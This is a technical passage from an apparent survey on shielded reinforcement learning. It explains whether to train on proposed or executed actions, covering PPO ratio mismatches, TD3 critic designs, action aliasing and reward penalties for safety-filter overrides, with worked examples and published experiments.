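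If the shield sometimes fails, importance weighting can recover the missing term, but the learner then ignores the shield's overrides, much as Q-learning does when it trains on executed actions. Suppose "safe" earns 4, "unsafe" earns 10 when the environment executes it, and the shield catches 99% of unsafe proposals. The expected update is 0.16 × (4 − 10) = −0.96, which favours "unsafe".

This estimate is also very noisy because the environment executes "unsafe" on only 0.8% of steps, and each of those gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.008 = 100. The update has a standard deviation of about 18 and a mean of −0.96. In longer episodes, the weights of successive steps can multiply together. *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the variance can be infinite and describes the common remedy of capping the weights. In this example, a cap of 10 would change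 the expected update from −0.96 to 0.48, so the policy would move in the opposite direction.

### Projected actions and the missing density

With continuous actions, the executed-action update has the same bias. Suppose the shield allows speeds up to 2 metres a second, and the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of proposals are above the limit, and the shield replaces them with 2. The gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is a − 3 for an action a, which is 2 for a proposal of 5 but −1 for an executed speed of 2. If every speed gives the same return R, the expected update is zero with the proposed action and about −1.08R with the executed one.

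Importance weighting in its usual form is undefined here because it needs a probability density for the executed speed. A density gives any single speed a probability of zero, but the shield executes exactly 2 on 84% of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) describes the resulting distribution as "Dirac-like" on the boundary of the safe set, meaning that probability concentrates there instead of spreading over a region.

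They prove that the learner can avoid the problem by never using that distribution's density. The gradient of the shielded policy's return is

∇J = E[ A(s, a_e) ∇ log π(a_p | s) ]

where a_p is the proposed action, a_e is the executed one, and the advantage is that of the shielded policy. In other words, the outcome comes from the executed action and the log-probability from the proposed one.

The proof first replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps actions slightly inside the boundary. Nearby proposals then lead to different executed actions, so the executed action has an ordinary density. This density equals the policy's density at the proposal, times a factor for how much the approximation stretches or squeezes the space around it. The factor does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient and leaves ∇ log π(a_p | s). Letting the approximation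 approach the true projection gives the result. Gros and colleagues support the result with this proof and illustrate it on one simulated two-dimensional system, but they do not compare the proposed-action update with the executed-action update.

The product-MDP argument gives the same formula more directly, because the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the product MDP unchanged. The argument also covers shields that use a fixed fallback or a random safe action.

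Both arguments require that the shield not depend on the policy's parameters. Gros and colleagues point out that some planning-based shields break this condition, because they choose the safe action partly by how closely the rest of the plan follows the policy. A simpler case is a shield that redraws from the policy until it gets a safe action. Changing the parameters then changes the replacements as well as the first proposals, and the formula omits the effect on replacements. With exact advantages, the update in a state where the shield rejects 80% of proposals has the right direction but only a fifth of the right size. Using the probabilities of the masked policy, which this shield reproduces, corrects the update.

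In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the proposed-action formula to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They train the robot's task policy with PPO, using the probabilities of the proposed actions and the returns from the filtered motion. Their shield is a neural network that also learns during training, so they hold it fixed during each policy update. On some trajectories they let a backup policy act instead, to collect data for the safety critic. They exclude those trajectories from PPO training because the task policy did not propose the actions in them.

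### Using the executed action's own probability

The executed-action update is incorrect because it uses the original policy's probability of the executed action. It should use the probability that the policy and shield together give that action. In the two-action example, that probability is 1 for any policy parameters, so its gradient is correctly zero.

*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) develops this method for the simplest kind of projection, where the environment clips actions to an interval. The executed action then has an ordinary density inside the interval and a positive probability at each end. The estimator uses the log-density inside and the log-probability at the ends. With the normal policy above, every proposal over the limit is executed as 2, which happens with probability 0.84. The gradient of this event's log-probability with respect to the mean is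 0.29, whichever of these proposals was made. The conventional estimator uses a − 3, which varies between proposals but also averages 0.29 over those above the limit.

Both estimators are therefore unbiased, and Fujita and Maeda prove that theirs never has higher variance than the other. Their estimator also works for several action dimensions if the policy samples each one independently, and the limits may depend on the state. A shield that permits a box of actions meets these conditions. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to a larger class of probability distributions and strengthens the guarantee on variance.

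For safe sets of other shapes, the program would have to add up the probabilities of all proposals that project to the same boundary point. Markgraf and colleagues note that this sum generally has no closed form. The proposed action's log-probability is noisier but can be computed without knowing the safe set's shape.

### Shielding the environment or the policy

The optimal values are the same whether a projection is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for one group of algorithms, the updates are also identical throughout training.

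The group consists of policy-gradient methods, such as A2C, that use random policies and calculate advantages from a state-value function. A common formula for this is generalised advantage estimation:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later steps receive. The formula contains rewards and states but no actions, so it gives the same advantage whether the program labels the step with the proposed or the executed action. The other half of the update, the log-probability, is that of the proposed action under both descriptions, according to Gros and colleagues' result. Two runs that start with the same parameters and settings and see the same data therefore stay identical.

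Markgraf and colleagues also ran A2C on pendulum, quadrotor, navigation and energy management tasks, and the two versions achieved the same return. They leave PPO out of the formal analysis because its modifications would need longer derivations. The argument still seems to apply to PPO, because its objective depends only on the advantage and the probability of the recorded action. It does not apply to methods whose critic takes an action as input, including those with deterministic policies.

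The choice of recorded action still matters despite the lemma. The lemma compares two ways of obtaining the proposed action's log-probability, and using the policy's log-probability for the executed action is different from both.

### Storing one action with the other's log-probability

PPO collects a batch of steps with the current policy and then makes several updates on it. To limit how far the policy moves, it compares the recorded action's probability before and after the updates:

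ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The objective for each step is the smaller of ratio × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where ε is often 0.2. The program usually calculates and saves log π_old when it draws the action, then calculates log π_new for the saved action during training.

With a shield, it is easy to save the executed action with the proposed action's log-probability by mistake. This happens when the policy returns an action and its log-probability, and the shield's code then overwrites only the action. A method's description can also leave unclear which action to use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes saving both actions in the buffer but writes PPO's ratio with a general symbol for an action, so the reader has to decide which one to use.

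The mismatch distorts the ratio before the policy has changed. In the two-action example, suppose the policy proposes "unsafe" and the program saves the executed action, "safe", with the log-probability of "unsafe". The ratio starts at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, far outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, as if the policy had already moved a long way from "safe". If the advantage is positive, the step counts at a quarter of its proper weight. If it is negative, the clipped term is smaller, so the step has no effect.

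The table gives the expected first update to the log-odds of "safe" for each combination. All steps have the same outcome, so the advantages of 1 and −1 represent errors in the baseline, and the correct update is zero.

| Saved action | Saved log-probability | Ratio on overridden steps | Update, A = 1 | Update, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proposed | proposed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| executed | executed | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
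| executed | proposed | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| proposed | executed | 4 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The error in the last row moves the policy towards "safe" in both cases, so it could be mistaken for a working penalty on overrides. But if the policy already proposed "safe" 80% of the time, the same error would move it towards "unsafe" whenever the advantage was negative.

Ratios can be more extreme with continuous actions. In the speed example, a proposal of 5 executed as 2 gives a ratio of about 4.5 if the program saves the executed speed with the proposal's log-density. Policies for robots with many joints usually sum one log-density per joint. With 29 joints, a shield that raises each log-density by 0.1 produces a ratio of about 18.

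Checking the probability ratios before the first update on a new batch can reveal both mismatches. The old and new policies are still the same then, so every ratio should equal 1 apart from rounding. Many PPO programs report the share of ratios outside the clipping range, which should be zero at this stage. With a mismatch, it will be close to the share of overridden steps if the shield's corrections are large. Dropout or a change in how the program normalises its inputs can also move ratios away from 1, but these affect steps with and without overrides, so comparing the two groups shows whether the shield is responsible.

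The ratio test does not detect the error in the second row of the table, where the program consistently saves the executed action and its probability under the original policy. The program can catch this error by checking on every overridden step that the saved action equals the policy's original sample. A designer can also run the two-action example with the baseline fixed at zero and average the first update over many batches. The average should be close to zero for both positive and negative returns. If it changes sign with the return, the program is probably training on the executed action.

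The program has to save the action the policy sampled, before any other processing. Many programs clip actions to the motors' range before passing them to the shield, so the sampled, clipped and executed actions can all differ. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the clipping by replacing the normal distribution with a beta distribution scaled to the action range. Each sample and its log-probability then always refer to an action the motors can perform. The shield can still change that action, so the program still has to save the sample from before the shield acted.

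## Actor-critic learners with continuous actions: what the critic is trained on

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. Like DDPG's, its policy outputs a single action, so the actor's update contains no log-probability. The actor learns from the critic's slope instead:

∇J = E[ ∇_θ π(s) ∇_a Q(s, a) ], with the slope at a = π(s)

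Suppose the action is a speed. The update makes the policy propose a higher speed if the critic's estimate rises with speed around the proposed value, and a lower speed if it falls. The critic therefore has to be right about slightly higher and lower speeds as well as the proposed one. Soft actor-critic uses the slope of the critic's estimate in a similar way, at an action drawn at random from its policy.

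The critic's update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. With a shield, the designer has to choose between proposed and executed actions for the critic's tuple, the critic's target and the actor's update. Under Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' rule, an off-policy algorithm can store either action, but this holds only if the three choices are compatible.

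### Where the shield sits in the update

| Design | Critic trains on | Next action in the target | Actor follows the slope at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in the environment | proposed actions | the next proposal | its proposal |
| Shield in the policy | executed actions | the next proposal after shielding | the shielded proposal |
| Bypass | executed actions | usually the next proposal | its proposal |

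When the shield is part of the environment, as in Hunt and colleagues' wrapper, the critic learns the value of proposing an action, including the effect of any override.

With the shield in the policy, the critic learns the value of executing an action. If Φ(s, a) is the action that the shield executes after proposal a, the target becomes r + γQ(s′, Φ(s′, π(s′))). The actor's update needs one more factor:

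∇J = E[ ∇_θ π(s) ∇_a Φ(s, a_p) ∇_a Q(s, a_e) ]

The middle factor is the shield's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each component of the executed action changes with each component of the proposal. During training, the program has to run the shield on stored states and differentiate it.

The bypass design stores executed actions but leaves the actor's update unchanged. The actor therefore follows the critic's gradient at forbidden proposals, where the critic has no training data. A designer can create this design accidentally by changing only the line of code that writes to the replay buffer.

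### An example with one action

Suppose an episode lasts one step, the shield permits actions up to 1, and the reward is −(a_e − 0.5)². The best action is 0.5, which is safe and earns 0. The policy currently proposes 1.6, so the shield executes 1 and the agent earns −0.25.

| Design | Critic's slope | Shield's derivative | Slope the actor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −2.2, at 1.6 | not used | −2.2 |
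| Shield in the environment | 0, at 1.6 | not used | 0 |
| Shield in the policy | −1, at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypass | undetermined, at 1.6 | not used | undetermined |

When the shield is treated as part of the environment, every proposal above 1 earns −0.25. An accurate critic is flat there, so it gives the actor no gradient.

When the shield is in the policy, the critic's slope of −1 correctly indicates that a lower executed action would be better. But changing the proposal slightly, say from 1.6 to 1.5, leaves the executed action at 1. The shield's derivative is therefore 0, and multiplying the critic's slope by it gives a gradient of 0, so the actor again stays at 1.6.

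These two designs stall in the same place for a reason. If both critics are exact, the value of proposing an action equals the value of executing its replacement:

Q_env(s, a_p) = Q_pol(s, Φ(s, a_p))

The two sides have equal slopes at every proposal, except at kinks such as the one at 1. Any difference in how the two designs learn must therefore come from errors in the critics or from how the program computes the derivatives.

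In the bypass design, the data contain no actions above 1. Consider two critics that both equal −(a − 0.5)² up to 1. Above 1, the first continues the same curve and the second adds 3(a − 1)² to it. Both are smooth at 1 and fit the data exactly, but their slopes at 1.6 are −2.2 and +1.4. An actor proposing 1.6 therefore moves down to the best action, 0.5, under the first critic but further into the forbidden range under the second. The second critic predicts a return of 0.75 for an action of 2, although no action can earn more than 0. The shield keeps executing 1, so no tuple ever corrects this estimate.

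The bypass design can therefore work in one run and fail in another, depending on how the network extrapolates. The closest published test is the relabelling experiment in Recovery RL, which also used soft actor-critic.

With a random policy, the stall is only partial. If soft actor-critic draws proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 12% of them fall below 1, where the slope is informative. With an exact critic, and ignoring the algorithm's bonus for randomness, the average slope for the mean is −0.06. This points towards the safe range but is far weaker than the −2.2 the actor would receive without a shield.

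### Action aliasing

The stall is a case of action aliasing, in which several proposals lead to the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues analyse it for shields that project a proposal to the nearest action in a convex safe set. They show that all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the boundary project to the same point, and therefore earn the same reward and lead to the same next state.

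When an action has several components, the actor usually loses the slope in only some of them. Suppose the shield limits two components, x and y, to at most 1 each, and the reward is −(x − 0.5)² − (y − 0.2)², calculated from the executed action. If the actor proposes (1.6, 0.6), the shield executes (1, 0.6). The slope in x is lost, but the slope of −0.8 in y remains, so the actor lowers y to 0.2. The proposal then stops changing at (1.6, 0.2), where the reward is −0.25.

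The problem is worse at corners. Every proposal with both components above 1, such as (1.6, 1.4), leads to an executed action of (1, 1), so the actor gets no slope in either direction.

Markgraf and colleagues describe the effect separately for the two consistent designs. With the shield in the environment, the correct action value and the advantage are both constant along the perpendicular line, which they call a flat-lining critic. With the shield in the policy, the critic avoids this flat region because it only evaluates permitted actions, but the shield's Jacobian is rank-deficient, so some changes in the proposal do not change the executed action. Earlier work calls this the zero-gradient problem.

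They illustrate both effects in a single state of a quadrotor task. They trained a critic on random actions and then moved one action along the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without a shield, the action reached the safe optimum. With the shield in the environment, it stayed outside the safe set, and its projection onto that set was not the optimum. With the shield in the policy, it did not move perpendicular to the boundary. In a similar navigation example, the action got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

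### Equal optimal values, different training

A proposal leads to the same executed action in both consistent designs, so it earns the same rewards. The projection also leaves permitted actions unchanged, which means any safe policy is available in either design. This is why Markgraf and colleagues can prove that the optimal values are equal.

This result does not guarantee that training will find the optimum. In the one-action example, the optimal return is 0 in both designs, but a policy that starts at 1.6 can stay at a return of −0.25.

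The stall is a problem only when the best permitted action is inside the safe set or at a different point on its boundary from the executed action. If the reward were −(a_e − 2)², the best permitted action would be 1, and every proposal above 1 would already be optimal.

Errors in the critic can also affect the two designs differently. With the shield in the environment, a neural network critic might round off the sharp bend at 1, leaving a small downward slope just above it that the actor could follow back into the safe range. An error could also create an upward slope there, but the agent would then try the overvalued proposals and collect tuples that correct the error. With the shield in the policy, the zero derivative comes from the projection itself, so no error in the critic can change it. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect action aliasing to do more harm when the shield is in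 the policy.

### Remedies for the lost slope

When the shield is treated as part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action a_p and the executed action a_e. Markgraf and colleagues use w‖a_p − a_e‖², where w is a weight. In the one-action example, this penalty gives the critic a slope of −1.2w at a proposed action of 1.6, so the actor moves towards the safe range.

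The same reward penalty does not work when the shield is part of the policy. The critic's input is the executed action, so it cannot distinguish a proposal of 1.6 from one of 3. Even if it could, the shield's Jacobian would still remove the slope in the direction the shield corrects.

One alternative is to add the squared distance to the actor's loss. This gives the actor a slope towards the nearest permitted action that doesn't pass through the critic or the shield. However, the slope shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches the boundary. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update in the example removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so the proposal gets closer to 1 but never crosses it. In practice, momentum or a change to the policy in another state might carry it across.

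The distance loss also considers only the current step. An action may be safe now but lead to a state where the shield has to intervene. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the total discounted penalty from each proposal onwards. Its target is

w‖a_p − a_e‖² + γ Q_pen(s′, a_p′)

where a_p′ is the next proposal. The main critic still trains on executed actions, and the actor's update combines the two:

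∇J = E[ ∇_θ π(s) ( ∇_a Φ(s, a_p) ∇_a Q(s, a_e) − ∇_a Q_pen(s, a_p) ) ]

In the one-step example, an exact penalty critic gives the same slope as the distance loss, because there are no later penalties. In a longer task, driving at the highest permitted speed might cause an override on the next step. The penalty critic would then have a slope even at permitted speeds and could push the proposal inside the safe set, where the main critic's slope takes effect again.

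This method requires the designer to store both the proposed and the executed action. It trains a separate critic on each, which differs from training one critic on two tuples.

The penalty critic also preserves the correspondence between the two designs, because it has the same objective as a shield in the environment with a penalised reward. The distance loss leaves out later penalties, so it does not preserve this correspondence.

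### Markgraf and colleagues' experiments

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs with TD3 on four tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane
- steering a robot to a goal around three obstacles, at least one of which blocks the direct route
- controlling a battery and a heat pump in a building, to keep the temperature near a set point at low cost

They tuned the learning settings without a shield and used the same settings for every shielded version. Each version had seven training runs, evaluated on ten random seeds. They tried four weights for each remedy: 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows mean returns, using the weight with the highest mean for each remedy.

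| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the shield clearly worked better in the environment than in the policy for every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small. Several runs with the shield in the policy failed to converge, which fits the prediction that a rank-deficient Jacobian does more harm than a flat critic.

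Both remedies improved the average return in all four tasks when the shield was in the policy. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss in the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks. Markgraf and colleagues explain that safety and performance are mostly compatible in these three tasks, so the best action is often inside the safe set. In the navigation task, the best action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, and the distance loss is enough for the policy to reach it.

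The reward penalty was less reliable. It helped in the quadrotor task and slightly in the navigation task, but lowered the average return in the other two at every weight tested. In statistical tests, at least one remedied version with the shield in the policy always matched or outperformed the version with the shield in the environment and a reward penalty.

These comparisons somewhat favour the remedies, because each remedy had four chances to produce a good result, while the versions without a remedy had one. The results also varied a lot, with standard deviations around 20 in the navigation task, so the difference between −26.1 and −31.0 is weak evidence for the distance loss over the penalty critic. Among the energy results, the paper lists identical figures for the distance loss under TD3 and A2C, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error.

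A higher return did not always mean fewer overrides. For the same versions, the average number of overrides per episode was:

| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 16.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 46 | 200 | 193 | 135 |
| Navigation | 84 | 80 | 82 | 44 | 43 |
| Energy | 17 | 3 | 23 | 16 | 12 |

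On the pendulum, the version with the best return relied on the shield far more than any other. In every task except navigation, the reward penalty led to fewer overrides than either of the remedies used when the shield is part of the policy. A designer who wants the agent to depend less on the shield might therefore choose a different version than a designer who only wants a high return.

Putting the shield in the policy also took much more computing time. Without a remedy, 10,000 training steps took 3.6 times as long in the navigation task, 6 times as long on the pendulum and about 12 times as long in the other two tasks. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to differentiating the projection with a general-purpose optimisation library. The projection was simplest in the navigation task, where the program only had to check that a point was inside a set. In the other tasks, it had to check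 that one set was inside another.

They also tested A2C, for which the two designs produce identical updates, but aliasing still affected it. On the pendulum, A2C had an average return of −177 and 170 overrides per episode. The best reward penalty raised the return to −25, and applying the distance loss to the mean of the policy's distribution raised it to −7. In the navigation task, A2C did best without any remedy, with a return of −19.5.

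### Cheaper derivatives and approximate ones

The computation time depends on the shield as well as the design. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, put a shield in the policy of a soft actor-critic learner that steers a four-legged robot. The shield checks whether the robot could still brake without hitting anything, using 120 distance readings and 20 future moments. It combines these 2,400 checks and several others into one linear condition on a control input:

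a·u + b ≥ 0

The nearest input that meets the condition then has a simple formula:

u_safe = u + a max(0, −(a·u + b)) / ‖a‖²

The program can differentiate this formula without an iterative solver. When the condition is violated, the derivative removes only the part of the slope along a. The robot's command has three components (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), so two directions usually remain for the actor to learn from.

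Cinun and Hu store the executed actions and train the critics on them. They apply the shield to the next action when computing the critics' target, and they differentiate through the shield when updating the actor. Their agent reached 90% success in training with 30.6% fewer environment steps than soft actor-critic without a shield. The two agents differ in both the safety of their executed actions and the actor's gradient, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

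A separate test of the gradient replaced the shield's Jacobian with the identity matrix, which assumes that any change in the proposed action changes the executed action by the same amount. Success fell from 61.4% to 6.2% in the test environment that differed most from training.

This approximation would work in the one-action example. The critic's slope of −1 at the executed action would reach the actor unchanged, and the proposal would move from 1.6 towards the safe range. But if the reward were −(a_e − 2)², the slope at 1 would be +2. The actor would then raise its proposal at every update, although the executed action would stay at 1. This drift away from the safe set is one possible explanation for the drop in success.

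In the test, the critic still evaluates the executed action, where it has data, and only the derivative is wrong. The bypass design evaluates the critic at the forbidden proposal, so the test is not evidence about that design.

Some shields change actions without removing the slope. In Bista's *Reinforcement Learning*, a code example for a drone limits transmit power to a range from 0 to 1, so a proposal of 1.6 has zero derivative, as in the one-action example. When the battery is low, the same code multiplies the proposed movement by 0.25. This keeps a quarter of the slope, because different movements remain different after scaling. However, the code also shortens movements that would have been safe.

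### Conflicting advice from 2026

Bista recommends training the critic on executed actions, arguing that it would otherwise assign outcomes to actions the environment never received. A troubleshooting table in *Reinforcement Learning* lists training on proposed actions as a likely cause of wrong action values. Bista applies the principle throughout the book, including to soft actor-critic with a projection layer.

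Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, appear to give the opposite advice. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a control policy, a safety filter and a model of the environment. They stress that the control policy's replay buffers must contain the unfiltered action that the policy proposed.

The two recommendations belong to different designs. Bista's recommendation suits a design with the shield in the policy, and following it also means shielding the proposed action in the critic's target and in the actor's update. Cinun and Hu do all of this. A designer who follows only the advice about the critic ends up with the bypass design.

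Bista's objection to proposed actions does not apply when the shield is part of the environment. Q(s, 1.6) is then the value of proposing 1.6 while the shield is running, and −0.25 is the correct value. It would be wrong only if the designer read it as the value of executing 1.6.

The advice also has no effect on critics that estimate state values, such as those in Bista's own code for PPO with safety costs, because they do not take an action as input.

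Dyna-SAuR uses a shield in the environment for its control policy. It creates two different tuples from each real step:

| Buffer | Action | Reward | Used to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | proposed | r − ‖a_p − a_e‖ | the critic and actor |
| Dynamics model | executed | r | the model of the environment |

Another control buffer holds steps simulated with the learned model, also with proposed actions and penalised rewards. The control policy trains with a variant of TD3. Its critic's target uses the next proposed action, and its actor follows the critic's gradient at the current proposed action, so the stored data, the critic's target and the actor's update all use proposed actions.

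The dynamics model needs to train on executed actions for the same reason that a shield's own risk estimates do. If it trained on proposed actions, then whenever the filter replaced a hard push with a gentle one, the training data would pair the hard push with the gentle push's outcome. Hard pushes would look harmless, and because the filter trains on the model's predictions, it could start to permit them.

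The filter also changes during training. Eisele and colleagues train a new filter in each iteration, then restart the control policy with empty control buffers so that the critic does not train on overrides by an earlier filter. They keep the executed-action data in the dynamics model's buffer, which stay valid.

Dyna-SAuR was tested with ten seeds on a task where a cart must carry an upright pole to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, and at most one per seed on the cart task. The ablations changed the filter's design but not the stored action, so the results do not show how much the choice of action contributed.

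### Checking which design a program uses

A designer can tell which design is in use by checking which action enters the critic's training tuple, the target and the actor's update. The designer can also compare the critic's values for the proposed and executed actions on overridden steps. If the shield is part of the environment and there is no penalty, these values should be equal, because both actions lead to the same outcome. A large gap means that the critic is inaccurate or has not trained on the proposed actions.

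In the bypass design, the gap can grow while the critic's training error stays low. In the one-action example with the misleading critic, the predicted return would keep rising as the proposed action increased, while the reward stayed at −0.25.

When the shield is part of the policy, the designer should also check the shield's derivative. Changing a proposal from 0.80 to 0.81 should change the executed action by 0.01, so automatic differentiation should give a derivative of 1. If the shield calls an external solver, automatic differentiation may treat the solver's output as a constant. The derivative is then 0 even for permitted proposals, and the actor learns nothing from the critic. For a proposal of 1.6, the derivative should be 0, and a value of 1 would mean that the program is using the identity approximation.

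## Adding a penalty when the shield overrides a proposal

An agent that trains on its proposals may have no incentive to stop making unsafe ones, because each receives the same reward as the action that replaces it. The designer can make unsafe proposals earn less than their replacements by reducing the reward whenever the shield overrides a proposal. With continuous actions, this penalty also makes the critic's value estimates rise towards the permitted set where they would otherwise be flat.

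A more common approach is to penalise violations of the safety constraints instead of overrides. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an override identifies an unsafe proposal before any violation happens. A working shield also prevents violations, so a penalty on them would almost never apply.

### Constant and proportional penalties

The simplest penalty subtracts a constant c from the reward on every override. The main alternative grows with the squared size of the correction:

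reward = r − w‖a_p − a_e‖²

Here a_p is the proposed action, a_e is the executed one, and w is a weight. Eisele and colleagues use the plain distance instead of its square, with a weight of 1. The three forms differ in how they treat small and large corrections. Suppose the shield limits speed to 2 metres a second and replaces faster proposals with 2:

| Proposal | Constant, c = 1 | Squared distance, w = 1 | Distance, w = 1 |
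|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

If the shield overrides proposals of both 3 and 5, a constant penalty is the same for each, so it gives an actor that proposes 5 no gradient toward the limit. Penalizing the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions gives a large gradient when the correction is large, but almost none near the limit. Penalizing the distance itself keeps the gradient the same size all the way to the limit.

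A constant penalty suits discrete actions such as "fast" and "slow", which have no natural distance between them. It can also suit a shield with a fixed fallback, because the correction is then the distance to the fallback, which is a poor measure of how unsafe the proposal was. For example, if the shield stops the robot instead of slowing it to the limit of 2, a proposal of 2.1 has a squared correction of 4.41, although it exceeds the limit by only 0.1.

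Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several forms of the penalty and got the best results by penalizing the squared correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Markgraf and Althoff in which proportional penalties often outperformed constant ones. A constant penalty can still help, as Krasowski and colleagues found in their benchmarks.

### Why the penalty belongs to the proposed action

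The penalty has to lower the value of the proposed action that caused the override. If the program stores the executed action with the reduced reward, the penalty lowers the value of the safe replacement instead.

Suppose a Q-learner in the ledge task trains on executed actions, and its values for "fast" and "slow" both start at 3.5. Without a penalty, the first override raises the value of "slow" towards 4, and the agent stops proposing "fast". If the program subtracts 1 from the reward on each override, the learner records that "slow" earned 3, and the value of "slow" falls below 3.5. An agent that explores 10% of the time then proposes "slow" on 5% of its visits to B and earns the full 4 on those visits. The value of "slow" settles around 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 3.05. The value of "fast" stays at 3.5 because the environment never executes it, so the agent keeps proposing the higher-valued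 "fast".

The outcome depends on luck, because an agent that happens to propose "slow" first would raise that action's value above 3.5 and keep choosing it. With a projecting shield, the same mistake lowers the value of actions on the edge of the permitted set, where the best action often is. In PPO, the penalty lowers the advantage, which makes the recorded action less likely. If the executed action is recorded, the policy therefore learns to avoid the safe action that the shield substituted.

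A learner whose critic needs executed actions can still use a penalty if the program applies it to a step before the override. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm while a person watches and takes over when the arm is about to fail. The critic trains on executed actions, including the person's. The method leaves the takeover unpenalised and reduces the reward on the steps just before it, when the arm was still executing its own actions, so the proposed and executed actions were the same.

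### When the best policy stays the best

Markgraf and colleagues write that a penalty changes the optimisation goal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that training with both a shield and a penalty should still converge to an optimal safe policy, because an optimal policy never proposes an action that the shield would correct. Both can be true, because the penalty lowers the return of every policy that triggers overrides but need not change which policy is best.

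Let J(π) be the return of policy π under the shield without a penalty, and J_pen(π) its return with one. Suppose some policy π\* has the highest J and never triggers an override. Then, for any other policy π,

J_pen(π\*) = J(π\*) ≥ J(π) ≥ J_pen(π)

So π\* is still the best policy, no matter how large the penalty is. Such a policy usually exists, because the agent can propose the permitted actions itself instead of relying on the shield to substitute them.

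One exception is when the shield can take actions that the agent cannot. Suppose only the shield's controller can go slow at B, and every action available to the agent there is unsafe. Each visit to B then triggers an override, and a penalty of 1 reduces the ledge's value from 3.6 to 2.7. If the detour were worth 3.5, the penalty would make the agent take the detour, even though the ledge is worth 0.1 more without the penalty.

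The argument can also fail if the agent cannot observe what the shield reacts to. In the water tank, an agent that sees only the water level, and not how recently the valve moved, can propose closing the valve at the right level and let the shield delay the change. A penalty lowers the agent's reward for every proposal made too early, so it may get a higher return by moving the valve less often than the task requires.

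A third problem arises during learning, when the agent can propose the safe action but does not yet do so reliably.

### The ledge task with a poorer detour

Suppose the detour yields 3.5 instead of 6. The best policy under the shield is now to take the ledge and go slow, for a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An on-policy learner still proposes "fast" on 20% of its visits to B, and each override subtracts 1 from the reward. Its average return from B is 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, so it values the ledge at 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 and takes the detour.

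This value is correct for the learner's current policy, but it leads the agent to visit B only rarely, so the agent gets few chances to learn to propose "slow" there. Without the penalty, the agent would have valued the ledge at 3.6 even while proposing "fast" every time.

In general, the ledge is worth 0.9(4 − cp) to an on-policy learner that pays c per override and proposes "fast" with probability p:

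| Penalty | "fast" 5% of the time | "fast" 20% of the time | "fast" 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.59 | 3.56 | 3.51 |
| 0.5 | 3.58 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 3.24 | 2.70 |

The learner avoids the ledge when the value is below 3.5, which happens when cp exceeds about 0.11. A penalty of 1 therefore does harm at the start of training but is harmless once the agent proposes "fast" only 5% of the time.

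Q-learning does not have this problem, because its target for the ledge uses the unpenalised value of 4 for "slow". Once it has learned that value, it prefers the ledge at any penalty size, even while exploring.

### Quadrotor experiments

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the squared penalty on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, in simulation and in real flight. Their shield is a model predictive safety filter, which uses a model of the drone to plan a sequence of control inputs at every time step. The plan has to satisfy the safety constraints despite a bounded model error, and end in a set of states where a backup controller can keep the drone safe. Among the plans that meet these conditions, the filter chooses one whose first input is as close as possible to the agent's proposal, and executes only that input.

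They made three changes to ordinary training:

- The filter corrects the agent's actions during training as well as afterwards.
- The reward falls by α times the squared correction, where α is the weight.
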